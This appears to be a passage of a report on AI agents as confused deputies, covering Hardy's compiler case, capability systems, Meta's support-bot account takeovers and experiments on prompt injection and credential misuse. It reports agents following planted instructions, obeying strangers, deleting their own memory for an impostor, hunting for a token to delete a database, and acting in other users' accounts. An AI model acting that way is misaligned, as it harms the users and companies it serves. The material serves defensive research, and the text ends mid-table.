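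| Case | Actions per day | Error rate | Destructive share of errors | Cost of each | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at the start | 200 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $100 |
| Person with the same permissions | 20 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $10 |
| Better model | 200 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $10 |
| Better model, ten times the work | 2,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $100 |
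| Narrower permissions | 200 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $1 |
| Deletions that can be undone | 200 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $2 |

The person in the table is as careless as the agent and can do the same damage, but the expected loss is ten times smaller because a person takes fewer actions per day. Even if Amazon's objection is correct about each action, the company could still have more outages when agents do the work.

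A better model reduces errors of every kind, including misread invoices that no permission setting would prevent. The company may then trust it with more work, and at ten times the work the expected loss returns to its original level. With narrower permissions, the agent tries to delete the wrong thing just as often, but the request usually fails. If no credential the agent can reach permits a particular deletion, the agent cannot carry it out directly, however unreliable the model is. The last row corresponds to Railway's 48-hour delay, which reduces the damage from a mistaken deletion but not how often one happens.

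An average loss of $100 a day can also mislead, because the company loses nothing on almost every day and $50,000 about once every 500 days. If it runs 100 such agents, it should expect a destructive error about every five days. These errors may also happen close together, since copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes in similar situations.

The calculation treats the four factors as independent, which is too simple. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes but be better at finding a token when it is blocked, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes would be destructive. The table also leaves out that narrower permissions block some actions the user would have wanted. At PocketOS this drawback would have been small, because the staging task did not need a token that managed domains. Without that token in a readable file, the agent could not have sent the request that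 deleted the database unless it had found another token with the same permissions.

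## The confused deputy

An agent can also cause harm by doing exactly what someone asked, if that person had no right to the result, as when Dana gets a payment approved through the shared service account. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that violates the intended policy by using its own authority for a requester who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run.

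### How a compiler destroyed the billing records

Hardy calls it a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. It happened in five steps:

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file, and the compiler would write debugging output there.
2. The company wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its staff had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
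3. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
4. SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed this, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

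Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence for an unrelated purpose. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Checking the file name doesn't fix this. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse BILL, but BILL wasn't the only sensitive file there, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one was added.

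### Ambient authority

The problem, according to Hardy, is that the compiler "serves two masters". Tymshare gave it its licence, and customers lent it permission to write to their files by running it. Alan Karp wrote on a W3C mailing list in 2022 that the call involves two arguments, one of which should use the user's permissions and the other the deputy's. The compiler had no way to specify which permissions applied to which argument. It gave the operating system a file name and an operation, and the operating system checked whether any of the compiler's permissions covered them.

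*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without choosing a credential, and the request succeeds or fails. This is convenient, and harmless as long as the program acts for only one party.

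The invoice agent's service account is ambient in the same sense. The host attaches the same credential to every tool call, so the accounting system can't determine whether a call serves the company's standing instructions, Dana's request or a sentence on an invoice. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's two masters to coding agents. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is the outside document or tool description the agent last retrieved.

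Surapani and colleagues note three differences between agents and Hardy's compiler. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Its authority passes through several people and programs. The hostile request can also arrive inside a document or email, whereas the Tymshare customer had to give the compiler an explicit command. These differences make it harder to diagnose the problem as Hardy did. A programmer could have found every line where the compiler opened a file, but an agent has no such lines to inspect.

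### A definition and its hard cases

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines the confused deputy formally. A privilege is a pair (o, r), where o is an operation and r is a resource, such as (approve, payment 88). Priv(X) is the set of privileges that X has. A confused deputy occurs when there is a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege;
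2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
3. U sends D a request;
4. D performs o on r as a consequence of that request.

The compiler meets all four conditions, with (write, BILL) as the privilege. The invoice agent also meets them if Dana asks it to approve payment 88 and it uses the service account to do it. If the agent ran under Dana's login, the second condition would fail and the accounting system would refuse the approval.

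But the conditions also cover programs that are working properly. On a Unix system, ordinary users can't write to the file that stores everyone's password data. The program for changing passwords can, and it does so because a user asks it to. This meets the conditions, yet it is what the program is for. The definition therefore needs a fifth condition, that the action goes against the policy the system's owner intended.

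Gallo deals with this by counting what a requester is entitled to cause, as well as what they can do directly. In his example, a customer has no authority over the banking system but is entitled to cause a payment, so a payment gateway that moves the money isn't a confused deputy. Similarly, users are entitled to cause a change to their own passwords but not to anyone else's. The exception for the confidential fraud list also fits, because Dana may cause a check against the list even though she may not read it.

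| Case | Requester lacks the privilege | Deputy has it | Request causes the action | Against policy | Confused deputy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer has the compiler write to BILL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User changes their own password | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dana has the service account approve a payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier's email makes the agent send mail as Dana | Only if the supplier is the requester | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on who the requester is |
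| Agent deletes something nobody mentioned | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The policy condition means that a table of permissions can't settle every case. Someone has to specify what each person is entitled to cause, and many organisations never write this down. Dana's employer deliberately kept payment approvals from her, which is good evidence that it didn't want her to obtain them through an agent. A manager could still argue that the company gave the agent approval rights to speed up this kind of work.

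The supplier's email is harder to classify. Suppose the agent handles Dana's mail with her token, and a supplier's message contains an instruction to forward a competitor's quotes, which the agent follows. If Dana is the requester, the first condition fails, because she is allowed to send her own mail. If the supplier is, all the conditions hold, because the supplier has no right to send mail from Dana's account.

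Researchers disagree about this case. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) limit the confused deputy to cases where the requester is the authenticated user who started the task. In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee can't read the personnel database, but the agent can. They would classify the supplier's email as indirect prompt injection, because the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the action didn't serve the user's objective. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) instead defines a confused deputy as an agent manipulated by injected content into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. By that definition, the supplier's email is the standard example, and the salary request doesn't qualify unless it involves injected content.

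It makes more sense to treat the supplier as the requester, because the supplier's words caused the action and the supplier had no right to it. But this makes the requester whoever wrote the text the agent followed, and no credential identifies that person. Siu and colleagues describe an ideal function that would identify which inputs acted as instructions, but acknowledge that real systems can only approximate it.

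Gallo's model offers a way around this difficulty by starting each request with a set of privileges, C₀, that the user selects from those they have. If Dana asked only for a summary, sending mail is outside C₀, and it doesn't matter who wrote the offending text. Someone has to specify C₀, which plays the same role as T, the set of permissions that the task requires. C₀ helps less when Dana has asked the agent to answer her suppliers, because it must then include sending mail. It would also have to limit the recipients, and even then it wouldn't control what the messages contain.

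An agent's own mistake falls outside the definition only if "as a consequence" has a narrow meaning. Nobody asked the PocketOS agent to delete a storage volume, but in a loose sense the deletion was a consequence of a request, since the agent wouldn't have been running without one. If a junior developer with no right to delete volumes had set the task, a loose reading would make the agent a confused deputy. Gallo's refined definition avoids this by requiring the request to designate the target of the action. Siu and colleagues use a separate term, task drift, for an agent that expands its own task. In their example, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and it also adds a frying pan to the cart because the recipe recommends one.

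### Prompt injection, theft and impersonation

Prompt injection is a way of influencing an agent, while "confused deputy" describes whose authority the agent used and for whom. The supplier's email is an example of both, but either can happen alone. Dana's request for a payment approval is a confused deputy case with no injected text. If a sentence on an invoice leads the agent to call the bill urgent in its summary, that is prompt injection, but the agent hasn't used any privilege that the supplier lacks, because the supplier could have told Dana the same thing directly.

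In credential theft, the attacker copies a token and uses it to send requests without the agent. One defence is to tie the token to a cryptographic key, so that a copy is useless without the key. Gallo points out that this does not prevent confused deputy attacks, because the request comes from the token's rightful holder.

An agent that impersonates Dana can't give her powers she lacks, but it can still be a confused deputy for other people. Anyone whose text the agent reads may be able to get it to use Dana's permissions on their behalf.

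A stranger might also pretend to be Dana, and the agent could then correctly apply the rules for Dana to the stranger's requests. The problem at Tymshare was different because the compiler had the customer's real authority available and used its own instead.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users "resolve account problems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram*). At the end of May, hackers used it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

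Krebs, drawing on a video the hackers released, reports that the assistant could add an email address to an existing account as part of its normal password-reset service. Whoever controlled that address could then set a new password. Meta describes a narrower power, saying the assistant could have a password-reset link sent to an email address. In both versions, a conversation with the assistant was enough to change who controlled an account.

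The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to April 17 and Meta's discovery of it to May 31. They list 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. The flaw may be older. Tangermann cites a 404 Media report that hackers on Telegram described it as several months old.

The total is an upper bound. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there, explains that the company counted users whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who did not use two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Some of those users may have been recovering their own accounts. SecurityWeek reports that Meta attached the same qualification to the figure it gave Maine. The Decoder wrote that "at least" 20,225 accounts were compromised,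 which treats the upper bound as a lower bound.

In its letter, Meta says that the support tool "functioned as intended" and blames "a bug in a separate code path". The system failed to check that the email address the person gave matched the one on the account, so it sent the reset link instead of rejecting the request. Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding links, and said it would fix the check before relaunching the tool.

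This was a confused deputy by Gallo's definition. The strangers had no right to reset other people's passwords, but Meta's recovery system could reset them and did so because the strangers asked. According to Meta, the system should have refused. The case doesn't fit Siu and colleagues' definition, because the strangers had not authenticated themselves as users of those accounts.

The Meta incident also involved a missing identity check, which was its cause. Tymshare's system had the customer's permissions available but used the compiler's, whereas Meta's system never established that the person in the chat owned the account. The usual remedy for a confused deputy, acting only with the requester's permissions, wouldn't have been enough, because people who need account recovery can't log in and have no usable permissions until the system verifies who they are.

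Ian Goldin, a threat researcher whom Krebs quotes, compares the attack to tricking human support staff and says that AI bots are equally vulnerable to persuasion. If Meta's explanation is right, though, the hackers didn't need to persuade the model. It passed on their request as it would have passed on anyone's, and the software that received the request failed to compare two email addresses. A more suspicious model might have stopped some of the hackers, but ordinary code should make that comparison. Meta had an interest in blaming the surrounding code rather than its new AI product, and it didn't say in its letter what information or instructions the model had.

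### Hardy's case for capabilities

Tymshare first tried to fix the compiler by letting a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the customer's authority, and an attempt to open BILL would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of permission besides file access. The rules for opening a file had already grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

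Access lists don't solve the problem either. Hardy leaves the proof as an exercise, with the hint that STAT needs protection too. If Tymshare leaves the compiler off the list for BILL, the compiler can't overwrite BILL. But the compiler must still be on the list for STAT, so a customer can name STAT as the debugging file and destroy the statistics. Requiring both the customer and the compiler to have permission for every request, as in U ∩ A, would prevent that. But customers have no right to write to STAT, so this rule would also stop the compiler from recording statistics. The compiler still needs some way to specify whose authority each request uses.

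Gallo proves a general version of this. No system can have all three of these properties:

- It decides each request only by what the program making it is allowed to do, without considering what led to the request.
- It lets programs have authority of their own alongside the authority that comes with a request.
- It rules out confused deputies.

Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The compiler would write statistics using its own capability for STAT, and debugging output using a capability the customer gave it for the debugging file. A customer who had no capability for BILL could not get the compiler to write there, because the file's name alone would not carry permission.

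*The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a similar approach in Unix, where a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. The compiler can then write to the file without using its own permissions to look up a name.

For the invoice task, Dana would give the agent ten references, each identifying one invoice and permitting the agent to read it. To get a payment approved, she would need to supply a reference that permits the approval, and she doesn't have one. With the service account, the value `4471` only names an invoice and the permission comes from the account, so the agent is in the same position as the compiler with its file names.

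Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic and promoted KeyKOS, the capability system he worked on there. He reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, but he gives no measurements. He also warns that adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Most companies that deploy agents would have to mix the two, since their accounting and mail systems already use accounts and access lists.

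### How much do capabilities prevent?

Miller and colleagues call it a myth that capabilities and access lists are equivalent. Many people thought they were two ways of writing down the same table, which has a row for each program, a column for each file, and cells that say what the program may do with the file. An access list is one column, and a program's list of capabilities is one row. Miller and colleagues point out that the table doesn't show how programs refer to files or how permissions change over time.

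With access lists, a program needs a separate way to name a file, so one party can supply the name while another supplies the permission. Miller and colleagues call the alternative "no designation without authority", meaning that a program that can refer to something also has permission to use it. They conclude that this common kind of confused deputy "simply cannot occur", because a malicious requester can't point a deputy at something the requester isn't allowed to use.

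They are more cautious about designs that only remove ambient authority and make programs choose which permission to use. A program that holds several permissions can still try each one until its request succeeds, and may then use a permission for the wrong purpose. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it searched for a token that would let it delete the volume.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, tested these claims in a small formal programming language. They agree that the two kinds of system differ, because in their language access control allows every program step that capabilities allow, and some others. But they prove that capabilities can't prevent every confused deputy attack.

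Under their definition, the program is safe if, for each location an attacker might want to change, the attacker either can't affect what ends up there or could have written the same value directly. Otherwise, the attacker has used a deputy. They add an exception for influence that the deputy accepts on purpose. For example, a customer who compiles a longer program may change the amount in the billing file, as the company intends.

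Capabilities stop the attack on the compiler, in which the attacker designates the file, but not an attack in which the deputy already has the right reference and the attacker supplies the value. For example, Dana's employer might give an agent a capability to update the bank details of one particular supplier. If the agent takes the new account number from a forged email, it writes the forger's number to the correct record, and the forger never has to name a record that is off limits. Rajani and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker corrupts a database they can't reach directly by sending input through a web server. An attacker can also influence which of two fixed values the deputy writes.

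Part of this dispute is about the definition. Miller and colleagues limit their strongest claim to attacks in which a malicious party designates a forbidden resource, and the examples from Rajani and colleagues don't contradict it. The forged email meets Gallo's four conditions and violates the company's policy, though someone could call the forged bank details a failure to check input and reserve "confused deputy" for Hardy's case. The company loses the money under either definition, so someone still has to check the values an agent uses, even when capabilities control what it can act on.

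Rajani and colleagues find conditions under which capabilities prevent every attack in their language. The main condition is that a trusted program never starts with a reference to anything sensitive that the attacker can't write to directly, and never reads such a reference from storage. They concede that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Useful deputies generally need authority that their users lack.

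Their alternative is to track where each value came from. The system labels a value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and refuses to write it to a location that requires more trust. The full version also tracks influence through the program's "if" statements. It prevents every attack in their language, but it also blocks some harmless programs. An agent might be blocked this way constantly, because anything the model writes after reading a supplier's invoice could reflect that invoice. Someone would then have to approve many exceptions.

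Confidential information poses a similar problem. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a check on capabilities that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. If Dana's agent is allowed to write to a supplier, a capability can limit it to that supplier's address but can't keep a competitor's prices out of the message.

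Longer tasks bring back some of the confused deputy problem. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) says that capabilities solve the problem for a single request, but that a program working through many steps may hold several unrelated sources of authority at once. Gallo agrees, and argues that a program can misuse a capability kept from one request by applying it to another.

The argument for capabilities also depends on the deputy using each reference for its intended purpose. The compiler's code could guarantee this by always writing statistics to one reference and debugging output to the other. A language model with both references might choose the wrong one, either by mistake or by following an instruction in a document. Software outside the model would have to keep the references separate, for example by making only Dana's available while the agent works on her request.

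## Experiments on agents that act for the wrong party

A language model has to work out from text whose authority to use when handling a request, and several research groups have tested how often it gets this wrong. In some experiments, an attacker hides an instruction in a document. In others, a stranger asks the agent for something directly, or the agent accidentally uses the wrong person's login.

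### Why a model confuses the people it works for

Siu and colleagues write an agent's next action as a random draw:

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here f is the language model, p is the user's request, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of the agent's actions so far and their results, and Mₜ is its stored memory. For the invoice agent, p is Dana's sentence, Tr includes the text of the invoices, and M might hold notes from a session with Priya. The model receives all of this as one stream of text. If it then calls a payment tool, nothing in the call shows which part of the text led to it, so anyone who wants to know has to infer it from the model's behaviour.

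Developers label the parts of a model's input and train the model to give a user's words priority over a document's. But nothing forces the model to follow this training. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls prompt injection "a structural feature, not a fixable bug".

A sentence also doesn't prove who said it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the usual chat formats have only one user role. When several people share an agent, the host puts all their messages into that role and adds their names as ordinary text. A model that reads "Priya says to approve it" therefore has no signature to check, whereas an accounting system can check Priya's credential.

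Telling the model to ignore every instruction in a document would make it much less useful. Dana may want the agent to follow the payment instructions on an invoice. Siu and colleagues give the example of a command to delete a certain file, which could be part of a clean-up the user asked for or an attempt to destroy data. The words are identical in both cases, so a filter that looks only at the words will either block the clean-up or allow the attack.

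The model also fills in the values of each tool call, so a forged email can change the account number on a payment without changing anything else about the call.

### What agent frameworks check

Most developers build agents with a framework, a software library that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit examined whether anything checks that the values in a call are authorized before the call runs, and refuses the call if they are not.

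All three frameworks limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values the model supplies are correct. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the input has the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes on the model's values. Stripe's toolkit restricts the agent to a list of permitted actions and a key with limited scope, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. An attacker's account number has the same form as a supplier's, so checking the form can't distinguish them.

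Mellafe Zuvic calls limiting which tools an agent can use "capability gating". This differs from Hardy's capabilities, each of which identifies one thing and carries permission to use it. A refund tool, by contrast, lets the agent name any payment its account can access.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The framework carried out the call on a mock payment system, but a check outside the model that used a list of approved accounts blocked it. Because the call was written in advance, the test does not measure how often a model would produce one. The audit also covers only default settings and public code, so it leaves out checks that developers can add and any on Stripe's servers.

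### How often models attempt an unauthorized call

In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions in material the models had to read and presented the forbidden action as necessary to the task. The 12 cheaper models, which a company might choose for large volumes of routine work, attempted an unauthorized call at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models.

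These figures count attempts rather than breaches. The models worked in a closed test environment where their calls could do no damage. In a company's real system, the same call might fail because the agent's account lacks permission or a person has to approve the payment.

Rates also varied widely within each group. Among the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air made the attempt every time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a rate of 0.98, so the other nine averaged about 0.47. Among the flagships, Gemini 3.1 Pro never made the attempt and GLM-5.2 had a rate of 0.087, but that group also had high outliers. A model's price is therefore a poor guide to its risk. Mellafe Zuvic gives no margin of error for the difference between the groups.

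In separate runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared the disguised instruction with a crude one that requested the same action. The disguise raised Mistral Large's rate from 0.027 to 0.459 and GLM-4.7's from 0.283 to 1.000, but Latam-GPT's rate in Spanish fell from 0.240 to 0.040, possibly because of how the test handled that model's tool calls. The comparisons show that a model can ignore an obvious attack and still follow one that resembles its assigned work. They all use one researcher's single-turn scenarios, so the rates could differ in longer conversations.

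### When a stranger asks

An attacker may not need to hide anything. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and access to Discord, a group chat service, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner who configured it and controlled its permissions, but other people could also message it.

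The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. They ran commands, listed files and transferred data, even when this didn't benefit the owner. One researcher told an agent that time was short and asked for a table of recent emails. The agent returned senders and subject lines for 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. It later returned the contents of nine unrelated messages.

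Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number contained in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it without removing the number or the bank and medical details. The researcher had no right to the number in either case, so the agent was reacting to the wording of the request rather than the requester's permissions.

Agents were also inconsistent about who their owner was. A researcher who had been asking for private information changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In the same channel, the agent detected that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused. In a new private channel, where it couldn't see the earlier conversation, it accepted the researcher as the owner. It then deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and let the researcher reassign administrative access. As in the Instagram takeovers,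 the first mistake was failing to establish who was asking.

Some attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, and another refused to alter stored emails even though it was technically able to. Two agents rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They checked the claim by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen. They reached the right answer because the owner still controlled the account, but an impostor would have given them the same assurance.

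Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, not to estimate how common they are, and gave their agents far more freedom than a careful company would. Yang and colleagues provide rates from a more controlled test of 26 models. In one scenario, the model guards confidential information such as a salary database. Only some of its simulated colleagues are authorized to see the information, and some of the others falsely claim to be. The model gets a privacy score for withholding information from unauthorized colleagues and a utility score for helping authorized ones.

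GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility, so it often failed people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but scored 91.1 for privacy. GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 and 92.9. Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test can make an agent look safer than it is. The colleagues and their records were artificial, and the test stated everyone's role. In a real office, the model might first have to find out who holds which role.

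### The wrong account with no attacker

An agent that serves many people may save their logins in one shared memory. If it once helped Alice with her airline account, it could later find her password while helping Bob and change her flight instead of his. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied this mistake in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with 99 users. The researchers put 763 of these users' past logins into a shared store, and a search program retrieved notes from it for each new task.

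Their study divides the harm into three events. Exposure (E) means that another user's credential reaches the model's input. Behaviour (B) means that the agent acts in that user's account. State change (S) means that the account is different afterwards. The probability of harm is then:

Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B]

The middle factor is the probability that an agent misuses a credential, given that it has seen one. The formula is exact in AppWorld because an agent can enter another user's account only with an exposed credential, and the study counts only changes that require logging in to that account. In a system where users can edit each other's files, harm could also occur without an exposed credential.

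With five notes retrieved per task, the notes exposed another user's credential to the model for 84.7% of the apps it needed. Across 54 ways of setting up the store and the search, this figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only giving each user a separate store eliminated the exposure. Agents rarely misused the credentials, however. An agent running on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash misused a credential in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three when they presented the logins as facts about the current user.

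In a harder test, So and colleagues then replaced the user's own login for one app in memory with another user's valid login. The username didn't match the name of the person making the request, and the agent could look up the right password through another tool. The researchers changed only the wording of the memory and ran each version on the same 35 tasks. The table shows how many runs acted in the other user's account.

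| Model | Plain record, no owner | Plain record, owner's name in a tag at the end | Note about an earlier session, no owner | Same note, naming the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

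With plain records, every model used the wrong login in at least 28 of 35 runs, and for each model, between 4 and 15 of those runs changed the other user's account. The second count understates the harm because it leaves out runs where the agent only read someone's mail. Checking whether the agent finished its task would also miss some of these errors. In one run, the agent used another person's saved card to buy the earbuds the user wanted, and it passed all nine of AppWorld's tests.

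Naming the owner in the note almost eliminated misuse, which fell from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1, including runs from an earlier set of tasks. The label also worked when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't simply matching names with usernames. Instructing the agents to use a stored credential only if it belonged to the requester was much less effective, reducing misuse from 31 to 13 runs for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5.

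Labelling a record with its owner's name helps only if the name is correct. When So and colleagues wrongly named the requester as the owner at the start of each record, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 32 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 30 of 35. They therefore recommend taking the owner's name from an authenticated session and using labels in addition to separate stores. They designed the replacement test to provoke mistakes, and the high rates depend on that design. When they put the user's own login back beside the other person's, misuse fell to one run for DeepSeek and none for Claude Sonnet 5.

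So and colleagues call this a confused deputy. Under Gallo's refined definition, it is the agent's own mistake, because Bob asked about his own flight and never designated Alice's, but the damage to Alice is the same either way.

### Stronger models

Developers report large improvements against prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in internal tests, up from 96.23% for an earlier model, so successful attacks fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

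A success rate of 2 in 1,000 can still be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 330 attempts. An agent that reads email from the public could easily receive that many messages. Real attempts aren't independent, though, since an attack that works once may work again and many others may never work.

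An attack's target also affects how often it succeeds. Many tests use a fixed target, an action chosen without regard to what the user wants. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares these attacks with ones whose target is close to the user's own task. For the invoice agent, that might mean paying the right supplier the wrong amount. On one standard benchmark, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.8% with a fixed target to 13.7% with a close one, and to 32.4% when the attacker had three attempts. Against Claude Opus 5, it rose from 0.7% to 3.4%, and to 7.5% with three attempts. These results agree with Mellafe Zuvic's finding that disguised instructions often work where crude ones fail.

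Newer models don't always do better. In *INFUSE* (2026), which covers somewhat older models, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 12.6% with the later GPT-5.4, but in only 8.4% with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.2%, but this was because a spending limit cut its runs short.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra and two related models controlled robot arms. Instructions hidden in emails, supplier updates and software output succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases, and the rate stayed in that range at every level of reasoning effort tested for Astra. Astra's failure rate over all the attacks and other hazards in the study rose from 72% at low effort to 94% at high effort. The 82% and 91% figures match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the samples may have been small.

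Astra's results may differ this much partly because OpenAI trained the model against an automated attacker and used attacks from the same program in its internal tests. Controlling a robot arm also differs from the office and browsing tasks that companies usually use to test injection. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for an agent that handles invoices. Together with the other tests, the figures suggest that stronger models still fail this way, but less often against familiar kinds of attack.

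Resisting hostile instructions may also do little to keep an agent from confusing two users when nobody is attacking it. In the test with plain records and no owner's name, GPT-6 Sol used the wrong person's login in 33 of 35 runs, the most of the seven models. It made better use of a tag than most of the others, but without one it rarely acted on the mismatched username or looked up the correct password.

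## Mixed audit logs

Because So and colleagues set up every request themselves, they could count how often an agent used the wrong person's login. A company investigating a real payment has to rely on its audit logs. Every entry can be correct and the logs may still not show who did what, because many systems record only the account behind a request. In a mixed audit log, a reader can't distinguish people's actions from agents' actions, or an agent's actions for one user from its actions for another.

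### One entry and four histories

Suppose an accountant who is tracing a payment finds this line in the accounting system's log, next to a date and time:

`dana, draft_payment, success`

At least four histories could have produced it:

- Dana drafted the payment herself by clicking a button.
- Dana asked her agent to draft the payment, and it did so under her login.
- The agent was working under Dana's login when it read a supplier's email and followed an instruction in the text.
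- A thief copied Dana's token and sent the request.

Each time, the accounting system received Dana's valid credential and a request she was allowed to make, so it wrote the same log entry.

No later analysis of that log alone can separate the four. Let L(h) be the entry that a history h leaves behind. If L(h) is the same for all four histories, any method that uses only L(h) must give the same answer for all of them, however sophisticated it is. Probabilities don't help either. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing the entry are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

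P(entry | supplier's email) / P(entry | Dana clicked)

The entry is certain to appear under either history, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An accountant who thought a click was nine times as likely as a malicious email before opening the log has no reason to change that estimate after reading the entry.

Evidence from outside the audit log might help, if another system happened to record it. A thief, for example, may have connected from an unfamiliar network address. Dana may also remember what she did that afternoon. But an agent on Dana's laptop has the same network address as Dana, and the program that runs the agent may not have kept its conversations.

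### Service accounts and unlinked logs

If the agent uses its service account, the log has the opposite gap:

`invoice-agent, approve_payment, success`

The accountant can see from the log that the agent approved the payment, but not who asked it to. Of the three people who might have asked, only Priya is allowed to approve payments, but a request from Dana or the receptionist would produce the same log entry. So would a nightly job that nobody requested.

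Records can also be mixed when each log is accurate. The chat program might record Dana's message, the tool server a call to `draft_payment`, and the accounting system a new draft from the service account, with no shared identifier, such as a request number, to link the three records. If Dana, Priya and the receptionist each send the agent a message in the same minute, and three drafts follow, there are six ways to match people to drafts. The amounts or suppliers' names may rule some of these out, unless the requests were similar or the agent changed the amounts.

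The accountant is really asking four questions, and each arrangement answers different ones.

| Question | Log shows Dana's login | Log shows the service account | Separate logs with no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which account made the request? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
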